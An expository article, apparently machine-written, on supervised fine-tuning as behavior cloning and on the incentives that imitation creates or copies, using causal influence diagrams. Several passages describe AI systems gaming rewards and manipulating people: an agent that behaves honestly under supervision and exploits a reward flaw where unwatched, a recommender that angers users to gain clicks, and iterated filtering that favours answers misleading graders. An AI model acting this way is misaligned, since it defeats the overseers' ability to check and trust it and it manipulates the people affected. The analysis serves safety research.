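# Supervised fine-tuning as behavior cloning, and the incentives it inherits from demonstrators

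## What are supervised fine-tuning, behavior cloning and an incentive?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of training in which a language model learns to predict answers written by people or other AI systems. Developers collect questions and instructions, obtain a good answer to each, and adjust the model until it gives those answers high probability. SFT is often the first step in turning a system that continues text into one that answers questions, and training on human ratings commonly follows it, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes. Because the model learns by imitation, the result depends on who wrote the answers, what they knew, and what they had reason to write.

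### From base model to demonstrations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which can be a single token but is more commonly split into two, "learn" and "-ing". Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The first stage of training, called pre-training, consists only of making these predictions on an enormous body of documents. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of about 128,000. The result of pre-training is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It has learned a great deal about the world, but it may follow a question with an answer or just as well with a list of further questions, since both occur on the internet.

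Fine-tuning uses a much narrower kind of text. Each example pairs a prompt, the input to the model, with a demonstration, the answer the model should learn to predict. Zeng and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Where is the capital of the US?" and the demonstration "Washington, DC". The demonstrator is whoever or whatever wrote the answer, typically a human expert but sometimes a large model that already answers well.

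Suppose a company building a chatbot asks a labeler, a person it pays to write demonstrations, where a little-known painter was born. She doesn't know, so she looks him up in a museum catalogue and types "He was born in Ghent." She doesn't write "probably", because she has just read the answer, and she doesn't mention the catalogue, because nobody asked for a source. The dataset includes only the question and her answer, so what she read is hidden information that the model may have no way to recover.

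### The objective and its best solution

Call the prompt *x* and the recorded answer *y*, made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on up to *y*_T. A model with parameters θ gives the whole answer a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

SFT searches for the parameters that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice it minimizes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum over tokens:

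$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The outer sum runs over all the pairs in the dataset. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model assigned a probability of 100 percent adds nothing to the loss, a token at 50 percent adds 0.69, and a token at 2 percent adds 3.91. The labeler's sentence has six tokens, counting the full stop. If the model assigns 90 percent to each of "He", "was", "born" and "in", 2 percent to "Ghent", and 95 percent to the full stop, the loss on the sentence is about 4.38, of which "Ghent" contributes 3.91. Training on this example can therefore lower the loss mostly by making "Ghent" more probable after those words. When the loss on each token is calculated, the model's input is always the labeler's text up to that point, never the model's own output. Engineers call this teacher forcing.

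What would a perfect score look like? Demonstrators differ, so the same prompt can draw many answers. Let *q*(*y* | *x*) stand for the probability that a demonstrator answers *x* with *y*. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, splits the expected loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

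We can write −log *p* as −log *q* plus log(*q*/*p*) and average each term over the demonstrators' answers. The average of −log *q* is the entropy *H*, which measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are. The average of log(*q*/*p*) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The entropy depends only on the demonstrators, so training can reduce only the divergence. The best possible model therefore gives every answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

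The model learns to imitate the demonstrators' mistakes too. Suppose the company puts the painter question to many labelers, and 70 percent find Ghent in a recent catalogue while 30 percent find Bruges, which is wrong, in an old one. A model that gives Ghent 70 percent and Bruges 30 percent has an average loss of 0.61, the entropy of the labelers' answers and the lowest loss possible. A model that gives Ghent 99 percent and Bruges 1 percent is much more accurate, but its average loss is 1.39, more than twice as high. The loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any answer that demonstrators give, so this form of imitation spreads a model's probability over everything the demonstrators do.

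*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how many recordings of an error-prone expert a learner needs in order to act as the expert would without errors. The expert acts well most of the time, but at each step there is some chance that a random error replaces the intended action. If the learner has only these recordings, the number it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if it knows the error rate. This is plausible because long recordings are rarely free of errors. With a 1 percent chance of error per token, only about 13 percent of 200-token answers contain no error.

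Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that if a model is flexible enough to represent the expert exactly, minimizing log loss brings the model's distribution over whole sequences toward the expert's. A standard measure of the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum. Zeng and colleagues point out that training can't do this for neural networks, and they know of no study of how much the remaining error matters.

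If a language model matches the distribution of its training text, the entropy of its output must equal its loss on that text. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compares the two quantities for OLMo 2, an open family of models, at several sizes, before and after SFT, and finds that they track each other. This is what the argument predicts, but the test is weak because a model's output could have the right entropy and still have the wrong content.

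### Why this is behavior cloning

Behavior cloning means learning a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by predicting a demonstrator's recorded actions. The idea goes back to research on driving. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a small network to steer a van from camera images, using the human driver's current steering direction as the desired output.

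SFT has the same form as behavior cloning. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to make the next situation. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) treat behavior cloning as the equivalent of ordinary next-token training for sequential decisions, and they count pre-training as imitation too. On this view, SFT changes little about how a base model learns. It mainly changes whom the model imitates, from people who write on the internet in general to the writers of a few thousand or a few million commissioned answers.

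Clones pick up their demonstrators' habits along with the skill. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes experiments in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times and a program derived autopilots from the logs. Each pilot's logs were used to build a separate autopilot, because the three could fly the same plan in different ways. For instance, a pilot can hold an aircraft level with the throttle or with constant small adjustments to the elevators. The autopilots also flew more smoothly than the pilots, because the program discarded rules based on a few inconsistent actions. Faithful copying of mistakes therefore comes from combining log loss with a flexible model, and cruder cloning methods can leave out some of the mistakes.

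### How reinforcement learning differs

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces an answer of its own, something scores that answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For language models the score, or reward, often comes from a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. Zeng and colleagues give the usual objective, here with the sign turned so that higher is better:

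$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *r* is the reward, *p*_ref is a reference model, such as the one that SFT produced, and the constant β sets how strongly the second term holds the new model close to *p*_ref. The important difference from SFT is where the answers come from, which is shown in the subscript of the expectation. In SFT they come from the demonstrators, *q*, and the dataset is complete before training begins. In RL they come from the model being trained, *p*_θ, so changing the model changes which answers get scored.

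With the painter question, SFT raises the probability of "Ghent" and lowers that of every other answer, without checking what the model would have answered. Under RL, the model might answer "Bruges" or "I don't know", and the reward would then make that answer more or less likely. Training can therefore reach answers that no demonstrator wrote. Zeng and colleagues give this as part of the reason models trained with SFT alone usually perform worse than models also trained with RL. It also makes the quality of the reward decisive, because a scorer that rates confident answers above correct ones will train the model to answer confidently even when it is wrong.

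Fan shows that fitting a model with ordinary log loss can reach the same optimum as the RL objective above, if the answers come from the reference model and each is weighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. So one can't tell from the loss function alone whether a model has learned by pure imitation. One also has to know where the recorded answers came from and whether anyone selected them by a score.

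### Three meanings of "incentive"

In discussions of trained models, "incentive" has at least three meanings, and a claim that is true under one can easily be false under another.

In one sense, an incentive is whatever would raise the training score. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess player, human or machine, that often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. This claim requires no knowledge of how the player works, only the assumption that it is "smart enough" to do what helps it win. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the idea precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causes and effects that mark a decision and a score. Several of its definitions depend on what all optimal policies have in common. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades in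 a population where the quality of a high school affects later performance and gender does not. Every optimal predictor responds to the school, so there is an incentive to use it and none to use gender. An incentive of this kind is a property of the objective and its environment, so one can establish it before any model exists. In SFT, the score is the negative log loss, which rises as the model matches the demonstrators more closely, so accuracy helps only to the extent that the demonstrators were accurate.

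The word "incentive" can also refer, in its everyday sense, to what the demonstrator gained by answering as they did. The labeler may earn a fixed sum per answer, which would favor a quick search over a careful one, or a reviewer may send back answers that sound unsure. These pressures affect which answers people write, and so they shape *q*, but their only trace in the dataset is the text itself. The theory of imitation doesn't require the demonstrators' reasons to be good. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can follow any policy and need not be optimal. If labelers leave out "probably" because reviewers dislike it, the best imitator leaves it out too, even though no reviewer will send its answers back.

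Finally, people also use a model's "incentives" to mean what the trained model itself tends to pursue. A low training loss does not reveal this. Bain and Sammut's flight clones could fly a whole circuit with "no representation of goals", only rules that linked situations to actions, and they could fail completely in situations that the logs did not cover. A large language model may well contain something more like a goal, but finding out would require studying the model as well as its loss. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar point about RL. It proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", arguing that a reward is a signal that changes a network and need not become one of the network's goals. The same caution seems to apply to log loss. Training selects parameters that predict the labeler's "Ghent" well, but this does not show that the resulting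 model values good prediction, or anything else.

Whether imitation creates incentives or copies them depends mainly on the training score and on why the demonstrators wrote what they did. The trained model's goals are relevant mostly when the demonstrator was visibly pursuing a goal, because a model that copies the behavior well enough might also pursue that goal.

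## Does imitating recorded answers give a model a reason to influence the world?

In ordinary SFT, the labelers finish writing before the model makes any predictions, so no prediction can change what they wrote. The argument that an imitator gains nothing by influencing the world depends on this fact. Causal influence diagrams make the argument precise and the questions it leaves open easier to see.

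### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues distinguish decision nodes, which the agent sets, from utility nodes, whose sum the agent is supposed to maximize. All other variables are structure nodes. An arrow normally means that one variable directly affects another, but an arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent can observe the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses.

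The graph shows only which variables can affect which others. To calculate anything, we also need a function for every variable except the decision. Each function gives its variable's value in terms of the variables that point to it and some random noise. The function for the decision is the agent's policy. Once a policy is given, the expected utility can be calculated, and an optimal policy is one that maximizes it.

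One can also use such a model to work out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. *X_d* is the value that a variable *X* would have taken if the agent had made decision *d*. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so changes attendance, which affects test results, but it can also affect test results directly, for example by letting students rewatch the difficult parts. If the lecture stayed offline and attendance alone dropped to the level it would have had with an online lecture, the test results would be a nested counterfactual. They isolate the part of the decision's effect that passes through attendance.

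The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same device. Let *U* be the total utility and *o* what the agent observes. *U* with the subscript *X_d* is the utility if everything happens as it does under the agent's actual policy, except that *X* takes the value it would have had under *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy π\*, some alternative decision *d* gives

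$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid o\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid o\right]$$

In other words, the agent's influence on *X* makes a difference to how well it does.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if some path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, then *X_d* is the same as *X*. If no path leads from *X* to the utility, then changing *X* leaves the utility as it was. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive. To see that a path makes an incentive possible, suppose the decision is between 0 and 1 and each variable along the path copies the one before it. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but if *X* had taken the value it would have had under 0, the utility would have been 0. A path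 shows only that an incentive is possible, because whether there is one depends on the functions, but the lack of a path rules it out whatever the functions are.

The paper's main example of a troubling path is a recommender system that chooses posts to show a user and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Suppose calm users click on 20 percent of posts and angry users on 30 percent, and inflammatory posts make users angry but are otherwise no more clickable than bland ones. The system then maximizes clicks by showing inflammatory posts, which gives a click rate of 30 percent. If the user's opinions had stayed as bland posts would have left them, the rate would have been 20 percent, so the whole gain comes from changing the user's opinions.

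Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of what the original user would click on. This removes the arrow from the user's changed opinions to the score. It works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the model is trained on data from people whom earlier posts had already made angry, its predictions will include the effect of that manipulation.

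### The diagram of SFT

SFT has a similar safeguard from the start, because its target is a record. Take the labeler who looked up the painter's birthplace. Her diagram has six nodes:

- the prompt;
- her knowledge, including what she read in the museum catalogue;
- her motives, such as her pay per answer and what reviewers send back;
- the recorded answer;
- the model's predicted distribution over answers, which is the decision;
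- the log score, which is the log loss with its sign reversed and serves as the utility.

An arrow runs from the prompt to her knowledge, because the question determines what she looks up. Arrows also run from the prompt, her knowledge and her motives to the recorded answer. The arrow from the prompt to the prediction is the diagram's only information link. The recorded answer and the prediction both have arrows to the score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws supervised learning in general in much the same way, with a label that does not depend on the system's answer.

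The only arrow leaving the prediction goes directly to the score. No other variable lies between them, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on the labeler's knowledge, motives, answer or anything else except the score. This result depends only on the arrows, so it holds however capable the model is and however the labelers behave.

Even in an answer of many tokens, each prediction affects only its own score, because teacher forcing keeps the model's own words out of its input. If the model were writing its own text, it could begin with a stock phrase that made the rest easy to predict. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, proves that in a diagram with several decisions, one can rule out an incentive by testing each decision separately and treating the others as ordinary variables. The test gives the same result for an answer of 200 tokens as for a single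 word.

The painter question shows the same thing in numbers. With labelers split 70/30 between Ghent and Bruges, a model that gives Ghent a probability of *p* has an average loss of

$$-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1 - p)$$

When labelers split 70/30 between two answers, a prediction of 90/10 gives a loss of 0.76 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms), against the minimum of 0.61 at 70/30. Making the model more confident than that doesn't change the labelers' recorded split, so it only makes the model worse at predicting them.

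Training also treats these numbers as constants. It computes how the loss would change with the model's prediction while holding the recorded answer fixed. For a model at 90/10, each "Ghent" in the data pushes the log-odds of Ghent up with a strength of 0.1, and each "Bruges" pushes them down with a strength of 0.9. Since 70 percent of the records say Ghent, the average push is 0.07 up and 0.27 down. The model becomes less confident until it reaches 70/30, where the two pushes balance.

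The model would do better still if every labeler wrote Ghent, since its loss could then fall to zero. In the terms of the theory, the recorded answer has positive value of control, meaning that an agent able to set this variable could get more utility. Carey and colleagues introduced their narrower concept because value of control also covers things that an agent has no way to bring about. For example, a chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could cause it. Similarly, an imitator would score better if its labelers were unanimous, but its predictions can't make them agree.

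The argument therefore depends on the diagram being accurate. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that a diagram is often an approximation and that an agent may find a route its designers missed. They cite the Super Mario game environment, where a player can run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. With a finished dataset, such a route seems unlikely, since the predictions are used only to calculate a loss. But some training procedures let a model's output affect its later scores, and those need a different diagram.

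### What an imitator gains from knowing

Although the model can't gain by changing the labeler, it can gain a lot by knowing about her. A variable has value of information if observing it before deciding raises the highest utility the agent can attain. The concept applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, which in SFT means every variable except the score.

This too has a graphical test. A variable passes if it could still carry information about the utility once the decision and everything else the agent observes are known. The number of words in the prompt fails because the model already has the prompt. The labeler's haste passes because, even when the prompt and the prediction are known, it is a clue to what she wrote and therefore to the score.

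Suppose that half of the labelers are in a hurry. Of these, 50 percent write Ghent, while 90 percent of the unhurried labelers do, which gives 70 percent overall. A model that doesn't observe which labelers are in a hurry has an average loss of 0.61 nats at best. A model that does can predict 50/50 for them and 90/10 for the rest, which lowers the average loss by 0.10 nats, to 0.51. With log loss, the gain from observing a variable is always the mutual information between that variable and the answer, given what the model already observes. This is the average amount by which observing the variable reduces uncertainty about the answer.

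The same calculation applies to anything else that affects what labelers write. If a labeler favors painters from her own region, earns a bonus for long answers, or has learned that a certain reviewer rejects the word "probably", that information helps predict her text. Information about what she read in the catalogue probably helps most.

None of this information is in the dataset, but the model may be able to infer some of it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It can't measure the person's physical activity directly, so it partly infers it from a fitness tracker's step count. In SFT, the model can similarly use the prompt and the words the labeler has already written to infer what the labeler knew.

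Suppose 80 percent of hurried labelers begin the sentence with "he" instead of "He", and 20 percent of the others do. After a lower-case "he", the chance that the labeler was in a hurry is 80 percent, so the best prediction for Ghent is 0.8 × 50 percent plus 0.2 × 90 percent, or 58 percent. After a capital "He", the best prediction for Ghent is 82 percent. The capitalization is evidence about the labeler, not the painter, but a good enough imitator will still use it when predicting where the painter was born.

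The other new concept in *Agent Incentives* is the response incentive. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change to the variable would change the decision. This is possible only if the variable affects something the agent observes and that observation is useful. The labeler's haste can't affect the model's prediction of the first token, but it does affect the later prediction of the birthplace, because haste affects the capital letter and the capital letter affects that prediction. Every optimal imitator in this example therefore responds to the labeler's haste, even though the dataset has no column for it.

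Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in their grade-prediction example. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, so every optimal predictor that uses the school as an input will respond to race, even if race itself is not an input. They suggest removing the school from the inputs. A developer using SFT could do something similar by correcting the capital letters, but could hardly remove the labeler's earlier words, since the model needs these to predict the next one.

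An imitator is thus like someone betting on a race that is already over but whose result she hasn't heard. Any tip about the horses or the jockeys helps her bet, including a tip that one jockey took a bribe, but she would gain nothing by bribing a jockey herself because the race is over.

A real model may not learn all of this. As Carey notes, the graphical tests can show that an incentive is present but not how strong it is. In the example, seeing the capital letter lowers the best average loss from about 0.61 to 0.58, so a model with limited capacity may well learn larger regularities first and miss this one.

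### From the diagram to a trained network

The diagram above describes training. After the model is released, people read its answers and act on them, so the answers do affect the world. *Agent Incentives* and related work can still be applied to this case, but only with an extra assumption. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses influence diagrams to represent the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimizes, which may differ from the true structure of the process that generates its data. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues write that a deployed supervised system continues to act as if its answer did not affect the label, whether or not it does. They call the utility of such a system "a kind of fiction", since its parameters no longer change and it receives no reward. They judge whether to treat it as an agent with this utility by how well doing so predicts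 its behavior.

This assumption is a reasonable way to predict how an imitator will respond to prompts like those in its training data. If SFT has taught the model to say "Ghent" 70 percent of the time, there is no obvious reason for that to change when someone is reading its answers. The assumption is much weaker for prompts unlike any in the dataset, because training never tested how the model would respond to them.

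A model can influence the world without a control incentive. If we add a node for what readers believe about the painter, with an arrow to it from the model's answer and no arrow from it to the score, the model has no instrumental control incentive on those beliefs. But an imitator that answers "Bruges" 30 percent of the time will still mislead people as a side effect. Carey introduces the term "impact incentive" for cases where every optimal policy changes a variable by more than some threshold relative to a baseline policy, whether or not the change helps the agent. If the baseline is a model that never answers, every optimal imitator in this example has an impact on what readers believe.

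The result can also depend on what one draws as the agent. Carey discusses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If one draws the whole system as an agent that maximizes reward over two steps, its first action affects the state at the second step, which affects the reward, so the agent has a reason to control that later state. But one can also draw as the agent only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate. Its utility is the estimate itself, so its effect on the later state looks like a side effect. The physical system is the same in both drawings, and Carey warns that a harmful influence on the later state could be just as finely tuned to the objective in the second as in the first.

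This objection is a good one against a quick reading of the SFT diagram. Suppose a demonstrator chose every word of her sales letters to get people to buy. A model that predicts the letters well will produce text tuned to have that effect, even though the diagram has no arrow from the buyers to the log score. The diagram correctly shows that SFT adds no reward for persuading anyone, but it can't rule out that the text will be persuasive or show whether a model that imitates someone with a goal also has that goal.

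The theory also assumes that the agent reasons causally, but Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may not. An agent could instead treat its own choice as evidence about things it can't affect, much as a voter might take her decision to stay home as a sign that people like her will stay home too. A missing arrow would not be enough to determine what such an agent tries to do, and the researchers suggest that explaining its incentives may require a different theory.

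Finally, these results are about optimal policies. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. More importantly, the training loss depends on a network's predictions, not on how it arrives at them. Two networks could both give Ghent 70 percent and agree on every other token in the dataset, while one used only learned associations and the other used an internal goal that happened to lead to the same predictions. They would have the same loss, so SFT would favor neither, even if they would behave differently on a prompt that no labeler had answered.

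## Which changes to the training procedure create that reason?

Ordinary SFT gives a model nothing to gain by influencing the world, because the only arrow leaving its prediction in the diagram goes to the score. Four features of the procedure prevent any other arrows. The labelers finish writing before the model predicts anything. Teacher forcing keeps the model's words out of its input. Nobody picks the training answers from the model's output. Training happens only once, so no later dataset can reflect what an earlier version of the model did. Developers sometimes give up one of these features to save money or get better results, and each such change adds an arrow from the prediction to something other than the score.

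An added arrow makes an incentive possible, but training may not act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses different words for these conditions. An incentive is "present" if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. It is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than by chance. Otherwise it is "hidden". It is "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. For example, a predictor would score better if it fitted the test set exactly, so an incentive to do this is present, but developers normally hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

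### Labelers who edit the model's drafts

Writing answers from scratch is slow, so a company might have the model draft each answer and pay a labeler to correct it. The corrected draft becomes the demonstration in the dataset. This adds an arrow from the model's output to the recorded answer, which already has an arrow to the score. The model can now have an instrumental control incentive on what the labeler records.

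In the painter example, suppose that half of the labelers now skip the search and approve whatever draft they receive, while the rest still split 70/30 between Ghent and Bruges. If the model gives Ghent a probability of *p* and its drafts are samples from its own predictions, the share of recorded answers that say Ghent is

$$s(p) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5\,p$$

If the model puts 70 percent on Ghent and 30 percent on Bruges, the recorded answers also split 70/30, and its average loss is 0.61 nats, as before. If it puts 90 percent on Ghent and 10 percent on Bruges, 80 percent of the recorded answers are Ghent, and its loss is 0.54 nats, down from 0.76 when labelers worked alone. Overconfidence now lowers the loss because the drafts lead labelers to agree with the model more often. In this example, 90/10 is about the best the model can do, and the gain doesn't come from knowing more about the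 painter. If the labelers who searched had favored Bruges by 70 to 30, the model would gain just as much by drafting Bruges too often.

The incentive exists, but ordinary SFT does not move the model toward this gain, because each update still holds the recorded answers fixed. For a model at 90/10, 80 percent of the recorded answers are Ghent, and training on them moves the model to 80/20.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* offers a close formal parallel. It studies agents whose supervisor can replace an action before it takes effect. In one test environment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, where rewards are higher. Either way, it can earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, aborts the real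 task at a heavy penalty to the agent.

The researchers trained four algorithms on this environment 100 times each, and each algorithm's policy was the same in every run. Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching it. One version of Sarsa, a related algorithm, did the same, and another retreated to the simulation, where nobody was checking. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and favors those with the highest total reward. It learned to do the task honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which fooled the supervisor.

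All four algorithms faced the same supervisor, so we could not have predicted the difference from a diagram of the environment alone. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody replaced its actions, whereas the evolution strategy optimizes the results it gets with the supervisor intervening. Therefore, to predict what a system will learn, we need a diagram of what its learning algorithm optimizes. SFT on edited drafts resembles Q-learning, since each update treats the edited answers as if the labelers had written them alone.

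Developers can also let the model's output affect which demonstrations labelers write. For example, they might read the model's answers and commission new demonstrations on the topics where the answers look worst. A model could then lower its future loss by answering badly on topics where all labelers write much the same thing, because the new demonstrations would be easy to predict. But the gain would come only in the next round, so training that minimizes the loss on the current dataset does not account for it.

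### Training on the model's own text

In on-policy training, the model writes its own answer and receives a score for each token. The scores can come from a teacher, a stronger model whose next-token probabilities the model should match. Developers also use this method, called on-policy distillation, to keep a model's answers within what it knows. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so every token affects the later text and, through it, the later scores.

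Let ℓ_t be the mismatch between the model's prediction and the teacher's at token *t*, given the text so far. The model is supposed to minimize the expected total of these mismatches over answers that it writes itself. The gradient of that total has two parts:

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \ell_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \sum_{s>t} \ell_s\Big]$$

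The left-hand sum improves each prediction while treating the text before it as given. The right-hand sum makes a token less probable if high losses followed it. It includes only later losses, because a token can't affect earlier ones. If the developer treats the sampled text as fixed data, the update includes only the left-hand sum. The model's influence on its own later text then has no effect on the update, even though the arrow exists. If the developer also sends the gradient through the sampling, the update includes the right-hand sum, which creates the incentive.

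Suppose the teacher begins half of its answers to the painter question with "He was born in" and half with "Sources differ". After "He was born in", the teacher names a city that it has looked up. The model hasn't looked anything up, so its later loss is at least 0.8 nats after that opening, but can be as low as 0.1 after "Sources differ". With only the left-hand sum, the model learns the teacher's 50/50 split. With both sums, and with the mismatch measured as KL(*p*_θ ‖ *q*), where *q* is now the teacher, the model minimizes its total loss by writing "He was born in" only about a third of the time. It imitates the opening slightly worse, but the total falls from 0.45 to 0.39 because it has to name a city less often.

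In this case the model influences only its own next words. But an agent that operates a computer gets a new screen after each action, so its early tokens can affect its later scores through files, websites and people who reply to its messages. A gradient that includes later losses would then reinforce influencing those files, websites and people in ways that make later predictions easier.

### Keeping only the answers that pass

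Another common method is to have the model answer many prompts, discard the answers that fail some test, and train on the rest with ordinary log loss. Each training step looks just like SFT on human demonstrations, but the model's answers now affect the grader's verdicts, and those verdicts affect the next dataset.

Filtering adds this path only if the model wrote the answers. If graders discard bad answers written by human labelers, they change which people the model imitates, but the model's outputs did not affect the verdicts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that in the usual kind of SFT, the data distribution is fixed and independent of the language model.

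Cloning the kept answers turns out to be a form of reinforcement learning. Let *r*(*y*) be 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails. RL on this reward would maximize the pass rate, *J*(θ), which is the sum of *p*_θ(*y* | *x*) *r*(*y*) over all answers. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = J(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \mid r(y) = 1\right]$$

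Failed answers contribute nothing to the RL update because their reward is zero. The update therefore equals the pass rate times the average SFT update on the answers that passed. As long as the current model wrote the samples, cloning the passing answers moves the model in the same direction as RL on the grader's verdicts, and only the step size differs.

The samples must be drawn fresh from the current model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that even ordinary SFT can be written as a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the recorded answer exactly. But this requires weighting each sample by 1/*p*_θ(*y* | *x*), which cancels the model's own tendency to write that answer. Although the formula looks like RL, the recorded answer is still fixed and the diagram has no new arrow.

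After the first update, the kept answers come from a slightly older model, *p*_old. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, work out what SFT optimizes from then on. They rewrite the pass rate as an average over the older model's answers and apply the inequality *x* ≥ 1 + log *x* to the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}\, r(y)\right] \;\geq\; J(\theta_{\mathrm{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[r(y) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

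The right-hand side depends on θ only through the log probabilities of the answers that passed, and SFT maximizes these. SFT on filtered samples therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate. The bound is exact at the start of training and loosens as the model diverges from the original model that generated the samples. The proof, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also sets out, assumes that the new model never gives an answer that the original model could not have given.

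A single round of filtered cloning is weak RL. Qin and Springenberg describe an agent that can pull one of two levers. The right lever always gives a reward, the left one gives a reward half the time, and the agent starts by choosing evenly. After one filtered round, it pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and is rewarded in five cases out of six. The best policy would always pull the right lever, but the kept data contain no record of the left lever's failures. When the kept samples are weighted by the probability the current model gives them, the agent learns to pull the right lever every time. Plain filtered cloning can get closer to the best policy by sampling again from the new model and filtering again.

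Repeated rounds of filtering and cloning can turn a modest bias in the grader into a dominant pattern in the model's answers. Suppose graders pass 90 percent of persuasive answers and 60 percent of plain ones, and the model starts by writing equal numbers of each. Out of 100 answers, 45 persuasive and 30 plain ones pass, so persuasive answers make up 60 percent of the kept data and, if the cloning is perfect, 60 percent of what the next model writes. Each round multiplies the odds of a persuasive answer by 1.5, so the share rises to 69 percent after the second round, 77 percent after the third, and 98 percent after the tenth.

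More generally, if *g*(*y*) is the chance that answer *y* passes, then after *k* perfect rounds

$$p_k(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, g(y)^k$$

This is the optimum of the RL objective that Zeng and colleagues give, with log *g* as the reward, the original model as the reference and β equal to 1/*k*. So ten rounds of sampling, filtering and imitating have the same result as RL with a fairly weak pull toward the original model, even though no labeler demonstrated persuasion and the code contains no reward for it. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the persuasive answers are more accurate, so the procedure would also favor answers that got past graders by misleading them.

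Draft editing can have the same effect. In the painter example, labelers approved Ghent and Bruges drafts equally often, so their editing favored neither. But say they approve 90 percent of persuasive drafts and 60 percent of plain ones, and rewrite the rest. Half of their rewrites are persuasive, the same share as when they work alone. If the drafts start out evenly split, persuasive answers make up 57.5 percent of the recorded answers after one round and eventually settle at 80 percent. Ordinary log loss then reinforces the model's influence on the labelers, because persuasive drafts are more likely to end up in the training data.

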